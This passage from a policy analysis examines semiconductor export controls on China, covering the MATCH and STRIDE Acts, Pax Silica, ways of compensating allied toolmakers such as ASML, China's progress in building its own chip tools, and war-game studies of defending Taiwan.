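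The EU seems much more willing to mention retaliation than to begin it. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, has said that the EU would "have a response" if the act hurt European companies. But Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade chief, reportedly asked ministers to handle the subject discreetly to avoid a backlash in Washington.

### The objection that one seller decides for all

Critics reply that denying a buyer technology requires every seller to refuse, so letting each country decide gives the most permissive seller the final say. The delay before other countries followed the first American controls let China buy more chipmaking equipment. It imported $5 billion of it in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites.

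When a country is the only seller, its power to decide on exports can help the United States. During Trump's first term, an EUV machine ordered by a Chinese customer contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale. According to amuseonx, Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, took an American intelligence assessment to the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch stopped the sale by letting the export licence lapse.

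For tools with several sellers, the holders propose consultation. The Americans complain mostly about sales that the existing rules allow. Sefcovic says that European controls are effective and that there is no leakage, but even if he is right, that only means that companies obey those rules. The rules are hard to tighten through Wassenaar, because adding an item can take up to three years and requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and the group's founding document forbids controls directed against a particular state. Consultation can therefore succeed only in a smaller group, as it did in 2023.

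The MATCH Act would not remove the need to trust the holder states either. Its reported eight-month deadline is nearly as long as the delay that let Chinese factories stockpile after October 2022. Until the deadline passes, Dutch and Japanese officials would still decide how many machines to let through to China.

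## The view that allies should share the duty through common rules and compensation

Some analysts want the countries that make chips and chipmaking tools to write one set of rules together and share the resulting losses, rather than leave the decision to Washington or to each state that holds a chokepoint. Their proposals include a small export control regime, payments to the allies that lose most, and a pact against Chinese retaliation. None of these exists yet. Pax Silica, the American-led group that the Netherlands joined in June 2026, comes closest, but its members have promised each other very little.

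### The case for deciding together

When several countries sell the same tool, any one of them can defeat an embargo by refusing to join it. Supporters of joint rules infer that each should have a say in writing them, since a government is more likely to enforce a rule it helped to write. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, the MIT researcher Sojun Park (2026) argues that the United States cannot slow China much without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment, and that its controls cost some of those allies far more than others. Park argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset these uneven costs if it wants the controls to last. As the earlier example of three suppliers showed, uneven losses can defeat an embargo even when it is worth more to the group than it costs.

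Some allied companies would also gain. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* points out that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer compete with Chinese factories for ASML's DUV machines. South Korea's memory makers would probably gain more from having weaker Chinese rivals. So a common fund could in principle collect from countries whose firms benefit, as well as from the United States.

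### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot do it

Governments already have a forum for export controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996 but does not include Taiwan. All 42 members must agree to any addition to its lists, and Russia has used its veto since 2022 to block controls on emerging technologies, according to Just Security.

Each member also decides for itself whether to license exports of listed items. If the members list an etching tool, Japan must require a licence to export it, but Japanese officials can approve a sale to a Chinese factory even if American officials have refused a similar one, and neither country will have broken the arrangement's rules. The arrangement cannot name China as a target, and it has no fund for lost sales and no penalty for a member that makes a sale the others dislike.

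Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement may go further than its control lists require, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023. Most proposals would therefore keep Wassenaar as a minimum and add a smaller group with stricter controls.

### A regime of six countries

Just Security proposes a group made up of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It would begin with controls on chipmaking equipment and later extend them to the rest of the supply chain. Germany would gain a say in where machines with German optics may go, which the Dutch alone decide today.

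Just Security expects a further benefit: if allies adopted matching rules, the United States would not need to apply its foreign direct product rule to their companies, so China could not use its new decree against foreign laws to punish them for obeying Washington. ASML would then not face conflicting US and Chinese laws. China could still retaliate against the Netherlands for the Dutch rule itself.

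Six countries can agree more easily than 42, but they would still need a way to decide. If the rules required unanimity, the Netherlands could veto a ban on servicing machines in China. If a majority sufficed, the other five could impose a loss that only the Dutch would bear. Majority rule without compensation would feel much like the MATCH Act to the outvoted country.

The group would also leave out some suppliers. Israeli companies make inspection tools, for example, and an Austrian company makes machines that bond wafers together. Either country could undo a control on the tools it sells, so the six would need to bring in other countries as they expanded their list.

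Membership would be voluntary, and Just Security proposes using trade agreements to encourage countries to join. Its model is the American trade agreement with Taiwan, which offers better access to the American market in return for matching export controls. Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations. The United States would provide the incentive by giving up tariff revenue and some protection for its own industries, so Congress would not have to appropriate money.

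Just Security proposes the MATCH Act as a fallback if a country refuses to cooperate. The allies would then make the rules together only as long as they agreed with Washington, so a state that holds a chokepoint might reasonably doubt that the responsibility was joint. Supporters could answer that an agreement any seller may leave without penalty does not solve the weakest-link problem either.

### The STRIDE Act

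A second bill in Congress could lead to such a regime. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act*, or STRIDE Act, in November 2025. It would put the secretary of state in charge, whereas the MATCH Act relies mainly on the Commerce Department. The original text (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require the secretary to seek common controls on chipmaking tools and their critical parts, and tighter restrictions on design software and servicing. It also covers photoresist, speciality gases and other materials, an area where Just Security sees a serious gap in the present American rules. Allies would monitor and enforce the controls jointly, partly to prevent backfilling.

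The original text of this bill offers allies no money and contains a penalty of its own, so it doesn't quite fit Just Security's description of the bill as the "carrots" to the MATCH Act's "sticks". The secretary of state would regularly assess whether each ally's measures were enough to "fully prevent" the transfer of chip technology to China and other countries of concern. If they were not, the secretary would explain the deficiencies and ask the Commerce Department to convene a review board, which would have 21 days to settle on a plan. The secretary would send the board recommendations for applying the foreign direct product rule to the ally's products and for blacklisting particular companies or research institutions.

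Allies would negotiate over the rules, but an American official would judge whether they had done enough. Hardly any country could meet the "fully prevent" standard, including the United States. The text still leaves more room for diplomacy than the MATCH Act, because it sets no deadline for allies and imposes no automatic penalties.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 44 votes to 0, according to Legilist's *STRIDE Act*, whereas eight members opposed the MATCH Act. Despite that support, the STRIDE Act is not among the three chip bills that Eastland reported were going into the defence law, so Congress may enact the threat without the negotiating mandate.

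### Paying for uneven losses

A compensation scheme based on Park's principle would first need a definition of loss. The two published figures for China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue differ by about €2 billion, and ASML expected that share to fall in 2026 even without the MATCH Act. A fund that used 2025 as its baseline would compensate the company for sales it already expected to lose.

The allies must also decide who receives the money. Paying ASML would offset the loss where it occurs, but voters might object to subsidising a very profitable company. Paying the Dutch government would be easier to defend and would direct the money to those who decide on licences, but ASML would still have a strong reason to lobby against the controls.

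Enforcement would be easier. A country that broke the common rules would lose its payment, so it would follow them as long as the payment was worth more than the sales it gave up, including any it could take from allies that kept the controls. The United States would be the obvious main contributor, since it has pressed hardest for the controls, and it would have to keep paying for as long as it wanted them.

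Allies could also be compensated with access to technology. Park notes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule gave trusted allies broader access to American technology than other countries. An ally that gave up sales to China could at least expect to buy the best chips freely. But the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, four months after Biden's officials announced it (Bhandari 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*), so an ally that had accepted access as compensation would have had little time to use it.

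Park also argues that disputes within the Trump administration over chip sales to China have made American policy less credible. In December 2025, the same month Pax Silica began, the administration authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to approved Chinese customers. According to Eastland, Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling them. An ally may still wonder why it should give up sales, even for compensation, to deny China something an American company might soon sell it.

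### Answering retaliation together

An ally may face punishment from China as well as lost sales. Victor Cha, a political scientist at Georgetown University, proposed in *Collective Resilience*, a 2023 article in *International Security*, that countries China has coerced, or might coerce, promise to retaliate together if it restricts trade with any one of them. Cha calculated that China's past and present targets sold it $46.6 billion worth of goods for which they supplied more than 70% of its imports. Few of these countries could deter China alone, but together they could threaten to withhold a lot of goods that it would struggle to replace.

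Suppose China would gain 3 units by forcing one of five countries to drop an export control. Each of the five can do China 1 unit of harm by withholding goods, but loses 0.4 units itself by doing so. The targeted country alone cannot make coercion unprofitable, but all five together can, since they would do 5 units of harm. If they promise to retaliate together and China believes them, it leaves them alone and nobody loses anything.

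If China tests the promise, each of the other four must accept a loss of 0.4 over a dispute that isn't its own. The pact still works if one member backs out, because the remaining four members inflict a harm of 4. If two back out, the harm falls to 3 and China no longer loses by coercing. Collective resilience therefore withstands defections better than an embargo, which a single seller can ruin, but each member is tempted to leave the retaliation to the others.

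Governments would have to agree in advance on what counted as coercion, because China often restricts trade informally and cites other reasons, such as health inspections. Each government would then have to order its exporters to stop selling, and those exporters would bear the cost unless the members pooled it. A country that failed to act would face no automatic penalty, but it could not expect much help if it were coerced later.

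The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument already applies the same idea to its 27 members. A wider pact could also make a toolmakers' regime cheaper, because the Netherlands and Japan would need less compensation for joining if they felt safer from Chinese retaliation.

### What the members of Pax Silica have signed

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part in the launch but did not sign then, although some early reports listed both as signatories. India signed in February 2026 and the Philippines joined in April. Nine more parties signed in June, including the Netherlands, Germany and the EU. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*.

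Taiwan has not signed the declaration, but it endorsed the principles in a joint statement with the United States in January. It also sent a deputy minister to the June summit as a "non-signatory participant" (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit*, 2026). Yet its trade agreement contains a firmer promise to match American export controls than anything in the declaration.

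*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) sets out what its signatories "encourage", "believe", "seek" and "intend". They say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology, and they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. The declaration doesn't list any goods to control or set up a voting procedure, a budget or a penalty for members that ignore it.

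The earlier version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, published around the launch, was tougher. It called for reducing "coercive dependencies" and building only networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The Australian text and the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* instead call the dependencies "excessive", and they omit the countries of concern and a tribute to President Trump. The softer text was probably easier to sign for governments that did not want to name China as an opponent.

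Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the European Commission described the declaration as "not legally binding" and said that joining would not affect European rules on export controls or foreign investment. The Commission also planned to ask the United States to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions, which it expected on the basis of a joint statement of August 2025. The EU was therefore looking outside the declaration for a guarantee of supply.

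French critics had called the pact "colonisation", according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. They feared that Europe would tie itself to technology and export rules set by Washington. Supporters replied that Europe makes too few advanced chips to stand alone and could shape the rules better from inside. Given the EU's conditions, the critics' fear about export controls looks premature, but it is easier to understand as a worry about American intentions. Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica*.

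A second declaration followed in San Francisco on 15 November. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces it in full. The declaration defines the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that the participants want to protect, and calls this protection "a shared endeavor". It proposes five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on security, but does not say what any participant must do when another is in trouble.

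Only ten countries signed it, including just two of the five holder states, Japan and South Korea. The Netherlands, Germany and the EU did not sign, at a time when the Dutch were trying to stop the MATCH Act. Their late arrival in Pax Silica does not explain this, because India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were not among the original seven either, and they signed.

### Which projects have money

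In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. DIGITIMES listed Japan's SoftBank and Singapore's Temasek as expected participants, and ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* adds Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that a search of public records did not establish that Congress had provided the money or that the department had spent any.

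The department also promised up to $50 million for PaxPass, a system to verify cargo and speed trusted shipments through customs. In August it invited bids for what appears to be the same project, under the name "Silicon Highway" and beginning in Panama. Applicants had eight days to apply. The public listing shows total funding of $0, which may just be a clerical omission.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* describes the largest plan, an industrial zone in the Philippines. At a hearing in August, Philippine senators were told that the zone could create about 200,000 jobs. The $70 billion of investment in the table is also a projection.

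| Project | Sum | Latest known state | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million of American aid, plus hoped-for outside investment | Intention announced in March 2026; no confirmed appropriation or spending | Bureaucracy Times |
| PaxPass cargo system | Up to $50 million of American aid | Bids closed on 20 August; no confirmed award by 17 November | Bureaucracy Times, Focus Taiwan |
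| Philippine economic security zone, 16.2 square kilometres | About $70 billion of investment projected over ten years | Planned | Australian Institute of International Affairs |
| Foundry School, a training scheme with Stanford University | No published sum | Announced in June 2026 | Focus Taiwan |

These projects concern spare capacity and the movement of goods, and none would compensate a company for sales it gave up in China. They offer the Netherlands, for example, little of what it would need to accept tighter controls on ASML. In *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026), the Dutch government gave different reasons for joining, chiefly investment, jobs and a stronger position in the chip industry.

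Membership might still be valuable in a shortage. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* interprets the group as a way of ranking countries, in which allies would get priority over other customers during a disruption. That would reward members for cooperating, and the United States could offer it without paying anyone. But the declaration contains no order of priority, so a member that ran short of chips would have to rely on American goodwill. The institute regards the declaration as a political signal that creates no new policy instruments.

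### Speed, strength and money

Pax Silica took eleven months to move from its first declaration to a proposal for working groups, while the MATCH Act came close to becoming law eight months after its introduction. Delay matters because Chinese factories stockpile while governments talk. Just Security blames the gap between the 2023 agreement and the Dutch licensing rules of September 2024 for a rush to buy older immersion machines, some of which now help make advanced chips.

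Defenders of joint rules can reply that the MATCH Act's deadline is nearly as long as the allies' delay after the first American controls, so a small group may act almost as fast by agreement as under threat. The group could be faster still if its members agreed on rules in private and brought them into force on the same day. Buyers would then have no warning, whereas a public deadline lets Chinese factories know exactly how long they have to buy.

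Critics also expect any agreement to be only as strict as its most reluctant member will accept, and the softened Pax Silica text supports this. For tools that several countries sell, though, the most reluctant seller already sets the limit on what China can buy, so a common rule even slightly stricter than that seller's current rule would be an improvement. The danger is greater for tools that only one country makes, because if the United States relaxed its controls on such a tool to match a common standard, China could buy something it cannot buy today.

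The objection about payment is harder to answer. The entire Pax Silica Fund, if Congress funds it, could be spent only once and would cover only about a twentieth of the yearly revenue that ASML's finance chief warned a full servicing ban could cost. Compensation would cover lost profit rather than lost revenue, so the amount owed would be smaller, but it would be owed every year, and the Netherlands would not be the only claimant.

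Tariff relief needs no budget, and the United States has plenty to offer while it is proposing new 15% tariffs on Japan and the EU. This could work fairly well for Japan, where one government controls both export licences and trade policy. The Dutch case is harder because the EU negotiates tariffs for all its members. Washington would have to lower tariffs for 27 countries to compensate for a loss that falls mainly on ASML and its suppliers, and German carmakers might gain more than ASML does.

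## Can the United States protect the chip supply chain alone?

The United States doesn't need to use compensation, tariff relief or threats to get allies to help if it can do the work itself. Whether it can deny China chipmaking tools alone depends on who else can sell China the same tools and keep them running, while its ability to defend Taiwan alone depends on distance, bases and missiles.

### Which tools only Americans make

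CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from early 2023, calls Washington's decision to impose controls before its allies did a gamble that could work only for a short time. The U.S. rules of October 2022 named 11 types of tool, all of which were used only for advanced chips and had no foreign substitute. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace them by itself, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

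Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out of these product lines because catching up with the Americans would have cost billions of dollars and won them little of the market. If the Americans had withdrawn from China, these firms would have had more reason to compete, since a newcomer could have had the Chinese market to itself. American control of these 11 tools therefore depended partly on allies choosing not to compete.

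Foreign substitutes already existed for many other tools. The research firm SemiAnalysis predicted at about the same time that Tokyo Electron would rapidly replace Lam Research if Washington restricted dry etching tools, which carve patterns with gas. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich report in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that the Dutch company ASM has over half the market for atomic layer deposition, which lays down films one atom thick. The United States has no leading supplier in lithography.

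CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared toolmakers' shares of the world market in 2019 and 2024.

| Tool type | Main suppliers' shares, 2024 | Change since 2019, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | China +9, United States −4 |
| Deposition | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | China about +5, Japan about −5.5, United States little changed |
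| Wafer polishing | United States 60% | China +8, United States −7 |
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | Netherlands +11, Japan about −11, China almost none |

Japan's share of both etching and deposition fell while China's rose, which suggests that allies did not take over American sales on a large scale. The Dutch gained share in lithography, but they took it from Japan and not from American firms. On these figures, the main threat to American toolmakers is Chinese competition.

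### What happened to sales in China

Global market shares can hide what happened inside China. Using company accounts, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (November 2024) found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, with 2024 estimated. ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of test equipment, also did better in China than in the rest of the world. In 2023, Chinese toolmakers supplied only 3.2% of the world's equipment and 9.6% of the equipment bought by factories in China, although the broker Bernstein put the second figure at 15%.

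So the equipment suppliers all gained despite the export controls. CSIS attributes this to Chinese factories buying early because they expected tighter rules. The heads of ASML and ASM both told investors in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb all the equipment they had bought. If they were right, the sales figures for those years mostly reflect fear of future controls and cannot show whether the existing ones worked.

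Reinsch and colleagues, also writing for CSIS, are more pessimistic. They argue that unilateral U.S. controls lead Chinese factories to replace American tools one for one with Chinese or third-country tools, even for older chips that the controls do not cover. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers with an interest in looser rules, paid for the report, but CSET also thinks the controls have almost certainly raised demand for Chinese tools.

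China's effort to replace foreign chip technology began before the export controls. A 2015 government roadmap set targets of making immersion DUV machines domestically by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from its supply chain. Research spending by Chinese toolmakers was growing very fast before 2022 and has grown somewhat more slowly since. The controls probably contributed to the effort by making Chinese factories more willing to accept inferior local tools.

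None of these data series can settle whether the United States could deny tools to China alone. CSET's figures start three years before the main controls and do not record where each tool was sold. The Netherlands and Japan also joined the controls too soon to leave a long period in which the United States acted alone. Records of which tools China's advanced factories bought, installed and kept running would be better evidence. If the factories' output suffered as much where only American suppliers had withdrawn as where suppliers from all three countries had, allied help would be unnecessary for those tools.

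### How far American parts extend American law

American companies can fairly easily avoid controls that apply only to goods leaving American soil. CSIS calculates that the three largest American chip toolmakers' sales to China rose from 1.1 times the value of American exports of such equipment to China in 2016 to 3.1 times in 2024, because the companies were shipping more from factories elsewhere. Applied Materials does half its manufacturing in Singapore, according to CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, which adds that companies also had older reasons for such moves, including being near Asian customers. In 2025 China's direct imports of chip tools from the United States fell by more than 34%, to about $2 billion, yet Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each made over 30% of their sales in China, according to a Nikkei analysis carried by KrASIA.

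The foreign direct product rule closes this gap because it applies based on the technology used to make a product, not where the product ships from, so it can also cover ASML and Tokyo Electron. In *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, Suri (2026), an analyst at the consultancy Capstone, argues that ASML would find it extremely hard to remove American technology from its machines. Suri expects a ban on immersion DUV machines to cripple China's production of leading-edge logic chips at scale if it is enforced effectively worldwide.

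That is a demanding condition. Dutch and Japanese authorities control the factories, customs records and company staff that American investigators would need. ASML's American light sources also give Washington less leverage over DUV than over EUV, because a Japanese company, Gigaphoton, makes lasers for DUV machines too. ASML could not escape American pressure by switching suppliers, since it would still need light sources from San Diego for its EUV machines. But cutting off those EUV light sources, the punishment ASML fears most, would also stop deliveries to Intel and to TSMC's plants in Arizona.

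The clearest gap in American export controls is in parts for chipmaking tools. Chinese lithography makers import many critical components from Japan, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports, and delays at the Japanese suppliers have limited Chinese output in 2026. American law may not cover a Japanese lens or motor that contains nothing American, but the Japanese government can block its export by requiring a licence.

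### Could Chinese factories run without ASML's engineers?

The MATCH Act would let American officials block servicing, which could reduce the number of working machines that China already has. A ban on new sales can't do that. Washington has wanted a servicing ban for years. Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines they had sold before the Dutch controls began.

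ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff inside customers' factories, according to ChinaTalk. They recalibrate the machines, swap worn parts and do preventive maintenance so that production can run day and night. The laser that makes the light in a DUV machine wears out, and an ASML engineer has to replace it, usually with a new one from Cymer or Gigaphoton. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says the machines need specialist maintenance about every six months.

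Estimates of how long the machines would last without this help range from under a year to indefinitely. ChinaTalk cites experts who think they would all be inoperable within a year, but itself doubts that the factories would stop. IO+ expected yields to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months, though a factory with poor yields still makes chips.

Much of this disagreement is about service engineers. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of theirs in China, often through Chinese subcontractors. If the companies left, those engineers would still be there, and factories could hire them at higher pay. Some specialised jobs require people from the Netherlands or elsewhere, but nobody outside the companies seems to know how many.

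Parts are probably the harder problem. It is unclear whether a ban on ASML's service would also stop Cymer and Gigaphoton from sending lasers. Beijing RSLaser makes a Chinese alternative, and unauthorised suppliers sell copies of many other components. Chinese factories already buy wafer stages, optical parts and sensors on secondary markets and have independent engineers fit them to older ASML machines, according to a Financial Times investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. They have also stockpiled spares and could strip some machines to keep others running.

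SMIC's loss of American servicing has been a partial test. The company has kept making 7-nanometre chips and is developing a 5-nanometre process, so it survived without American service for its etching, deposition and inspection tools, at least with Japanese and Chinese suppliers to turn to. Lithography was not tested, because ASML kept servicing its machines throughout. Those machines would also be harder to do without, since no Chinese company can yet replace them in quantity. According to ChinaTalk, losing them might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

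The effect on AI chips would also depend on how many machines those chips need, which may be few. The American Enterprise Institute puts the theoretical limit of one modern DUV machine at 2.4 million exposures a year. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which are done up to four times, so each wafer might need 120 exposures. If a wafer holds 60 large AI dies (the pieces of silicon that become chips) and only one in five works, Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies for 2026 would require about 133,000 wafers and 16 million exposures. Seven machines could do that if they never stopped, or perhaps 15 to 20 at realistic speeds.

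China has at least 340 lithography machines. If this rough arithmetic is close, poor yields, scarce memory and a shortage of other equipment limit Huawei more than the number of lithography machines does. The Chinese government could also reserve the best engineers and parts for a few dozen machines making AI chips. A servicing ban would then hurt production of ordinary chips first, including the 28-nanometre chips used in cars and electronics. China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply of those chips. But the finest layers need the most exact alignment, so a badly maintained machine becomes useless for AI chips long before it becomes useless for simpler ones.

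A ban on servicing could also help China learn how ASML's machines work. ASML has wanted to keep servicing them partly to stop sensitive information leaking to Chinese firms that might take over the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. In the Hindustan Times article, a pseudonymous lithography veteran said the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned toolmaker, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. CNAS's reply that Chinese engineers already learn from ASML's presence is fair, but an engineer learns less by assisting ASML than by dismantling a machine.

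Deciding the matter would require knowing how many hours a month DUV machines at a cut-off factory run, and how their yields change, for about two years after the last authorised visit. Chinese factories have strong reasons to hide those numbers, but outsiders might still be able to infer them by taking apart Huawei's products and counting how many it ships.

### How quickly China is replacing foreign tools

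Chinese toolmakers have grown a good deal since CSIS collected its figures. China's semiconductor industry association says that Chinese factories bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) cites a lower range of 20–30%, and Bernstein puts the share at just over a quarter in 2026. Naura, the biggest Chinese toolmaker, became the world's fifth-largest by sales in 2025, ahead of KLA.

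Progress varies widely by type of tool. According to the association, Chinese suppliers provide more than 40% of etching and deposition tools, 25% of measuring tools and 18% of lithography tools. The lithography figure is much higher than other estimates of about 1% because most of the machines it includes are simple ones for older chips and packaging. In atomic layer deposition, which matters most for the newest chips, China had less than 1% of the world market in 2024, according to CSET.

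Aishengna planned to build about five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to a July 2026 report described by Tom's Hardware. ASML ships about 130 a year. The Financial Times compared an earlier version of the Chinese machine with a model ASML introduced in 2008. The first customers will use the new machines for testing, and the machines' speed and accuracy are not public. If a servicing ban disabled even a tenth of the 340 ASML machines in China, the country would lose the use of 34 machines, more than the roughly 25 that Aishengna planned to build over the two years.

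That advantage may not last long. The bank UBS expects China to make immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce (2026). UBS thinks China is unlikely to make EUV machines within the next decade, or within this decade according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. A laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype that produces EUV light, but it had not printed a wafer by the summer of 2026. Beijing wants the prototype to make chips by 2028, but people who know the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

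China could withstand a ban on chipmaking equipment for longer because it has stockpiled machines. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese buyers took about 90 immersion machines in 2024, or 70% of ASML's sales of that type. China's imports of chipmaking equipment set another record in 2025, according to Silverado (2026), a Washington policy group. If a ban began in late 2027, China could therefore already have several years' supply of machines, and its own production could be starting to grow.

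These machines are a poor substitute for EUV, however many China has. SMIC spends an estimated 40–50% more than TSMC to make 5-nanometre chips, with yields as low as 20%. Insiders put the yield on its current advanced chips at about 40%, when 80% is normal. David Dai of Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits further with the tools they have. EUV is therefore still the strongest case of successful denial, and that denial depended on a Dutch refusal that American law could not have compelled at the time.

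### Defending Taiwan in a war game

An export rule can work without military force, but the factories that China cannot copy are in Taiwan, which China might attack. The best-known public study of an invasion is *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), in which Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran a war game for CSIS 24 times. They set the invasion in 2026, with no use of nuclear weapons, and varied the assumptions about both sides' weapons, readiness and allies.

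In most runs the invasion failed and Taiwan stayed self-governing, but losses were heavy. In three weeks, the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships, and about 3,200 of its troops were killed. Japan lost more than 100 combat aircraft and 26 warships. China lost about 138 major ships, and about 10,000 of its troops were killed and tens of thousands captured.

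The victories depended on Taiwan's army holding the beaches and on American forces joining the fight directly and at once, with enough long-range missiles to sink the invasion fleet. They also depended on American aircraft flying from bases in Japan, which the study calls the linchpin of the defence. Okinawa is roughly 650 kilometres from Taipei. Guam, the nearest large base on American soil, is about 2,700 kilometres away, so fighters flying from there need refuelling in the air and can make far fewer flights. China won when Taiwan fought alone, and also in a deliberately harsh scenario in which Japan stayed neutral.

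This is the study's most important finding for burden-sharing. Japan provides bases closer to the fighting than Guam, and the United States can't buy or build a substitute elsewhere. Providing them also puts Japan at great risk, since Chinese missiles destroyed most of the lost aircraft on the ground, many of them at Japanese bases.

The 24 runs do not give a probability of winning, because they share the same designers and many of the same rules. An error in the estimate of how well missiles penetrate a ship's defences, for example, would affect all of them. The designers also had to assume that an American president would fight, and the Taiwanese worry most that one would not. A game that ends after a few weeks also leaves out a long war, in which China's much larger industry would matter more.

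### A blockade and the factories' electricity

China could also try to cut off the island without landing. *Lights Out?* (2025), another CSIS study by the same three researchers, examined this in 26 games. The researchers fixed in advance how violent each side would be in 21 games and let the players choose in the other five. The scenarios ranged from Chinese coastguard ships boarding merchant vessels to open war.

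Energy was Taiwan's weakest point. Without imports, its natural gas would run out in about ten days, its coal in seven weeks and its oil in 20 weeks. American convoys could generally get supplies through, but with heavy losses of ships and crews, and the players found escalation hard to control.

Chip factories need uninterrupted power, and gas generates nearly half of Taiwan's electricity. If the United States broke a blockade in the second month, it could save Taiwan's independence but still be too late to prevent a long halt in chip production. Production could also stop for a long time even if an invasion were defeated. So a United States strong enough to defend Taiwan would not necessarily protect the chip supply. Protecting it would require larger fuel stocks on the island, which Taiwan has to provide, and spare factories elsewhere, many of which Taiwanese companies are building.

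### Who would pay if the defence failed

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion in its first year, or 10% of global output. It put the loss at 40% of national output for Taiwan, 23% for South Korea, 17% for China, 13.5% for Japan and 6.7% for the United States. It estimated that a blockade without a war would reduce global output by about 5%.

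The United States would lose roughly $1.9 trillion, less than a fifth of the total. Relative to the size of their economies, Japan would lose twice as much as the United States and South Korea more than three times as much. This supports the American argument that Asian allies should contribute heavily to deterrence. But it also gives the United States a reason to provide too little deterrence, as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory predicts.

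These estimates combine lost chips with disrupted shipping, sanctions and financial panic. In 2022, the Rhodium Group, a research firm, tried to isolate the chip losses and estimated that companies relying on Taiwan's chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion in revenue a year under a blockade. Both studies predate most of the boom in AI spending, so the chip losses, at least, would probably be larger now. Both also rely on an uncertain assumption about how fast factories would recover, which affects the total more than almost any other.

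### Missiles and ships

In the CSIS invasion games, American forces typically used up their long-range anti-ship missiles, then about 450, within the first week. The exact size of current stocks is secret, but some public estimates show how quickly a war uses up missiles. In June 2025 American forces fired an estimated 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, during 12 days of helping to defend Israel. That may have been a quarter of the country's stock. The war in Iran in 2026 added to the demand for such weapons.

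The Pentagon has since ordered much faster production. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed to raise yearly output of THAAD interceptors from 96 to 400, and of the newest Patriot interceptors from about 600 to 2,000 over seven years. Those increases will help little in a crisis in the next year or two. Ukraine, Israel, the Gulf states and Taiwan also all want some of the same missiles.

Ships take even longer to build. The US Navy has just under 300, spread around the world. China's navy had more than 370 in 2024, by the Pentagon's count, most of them in Asia. Submarines were among the most effective American weapons in the invasion war games, but American shipyards have recently delivered about 1.2 attack submarines a year against a goal of two.

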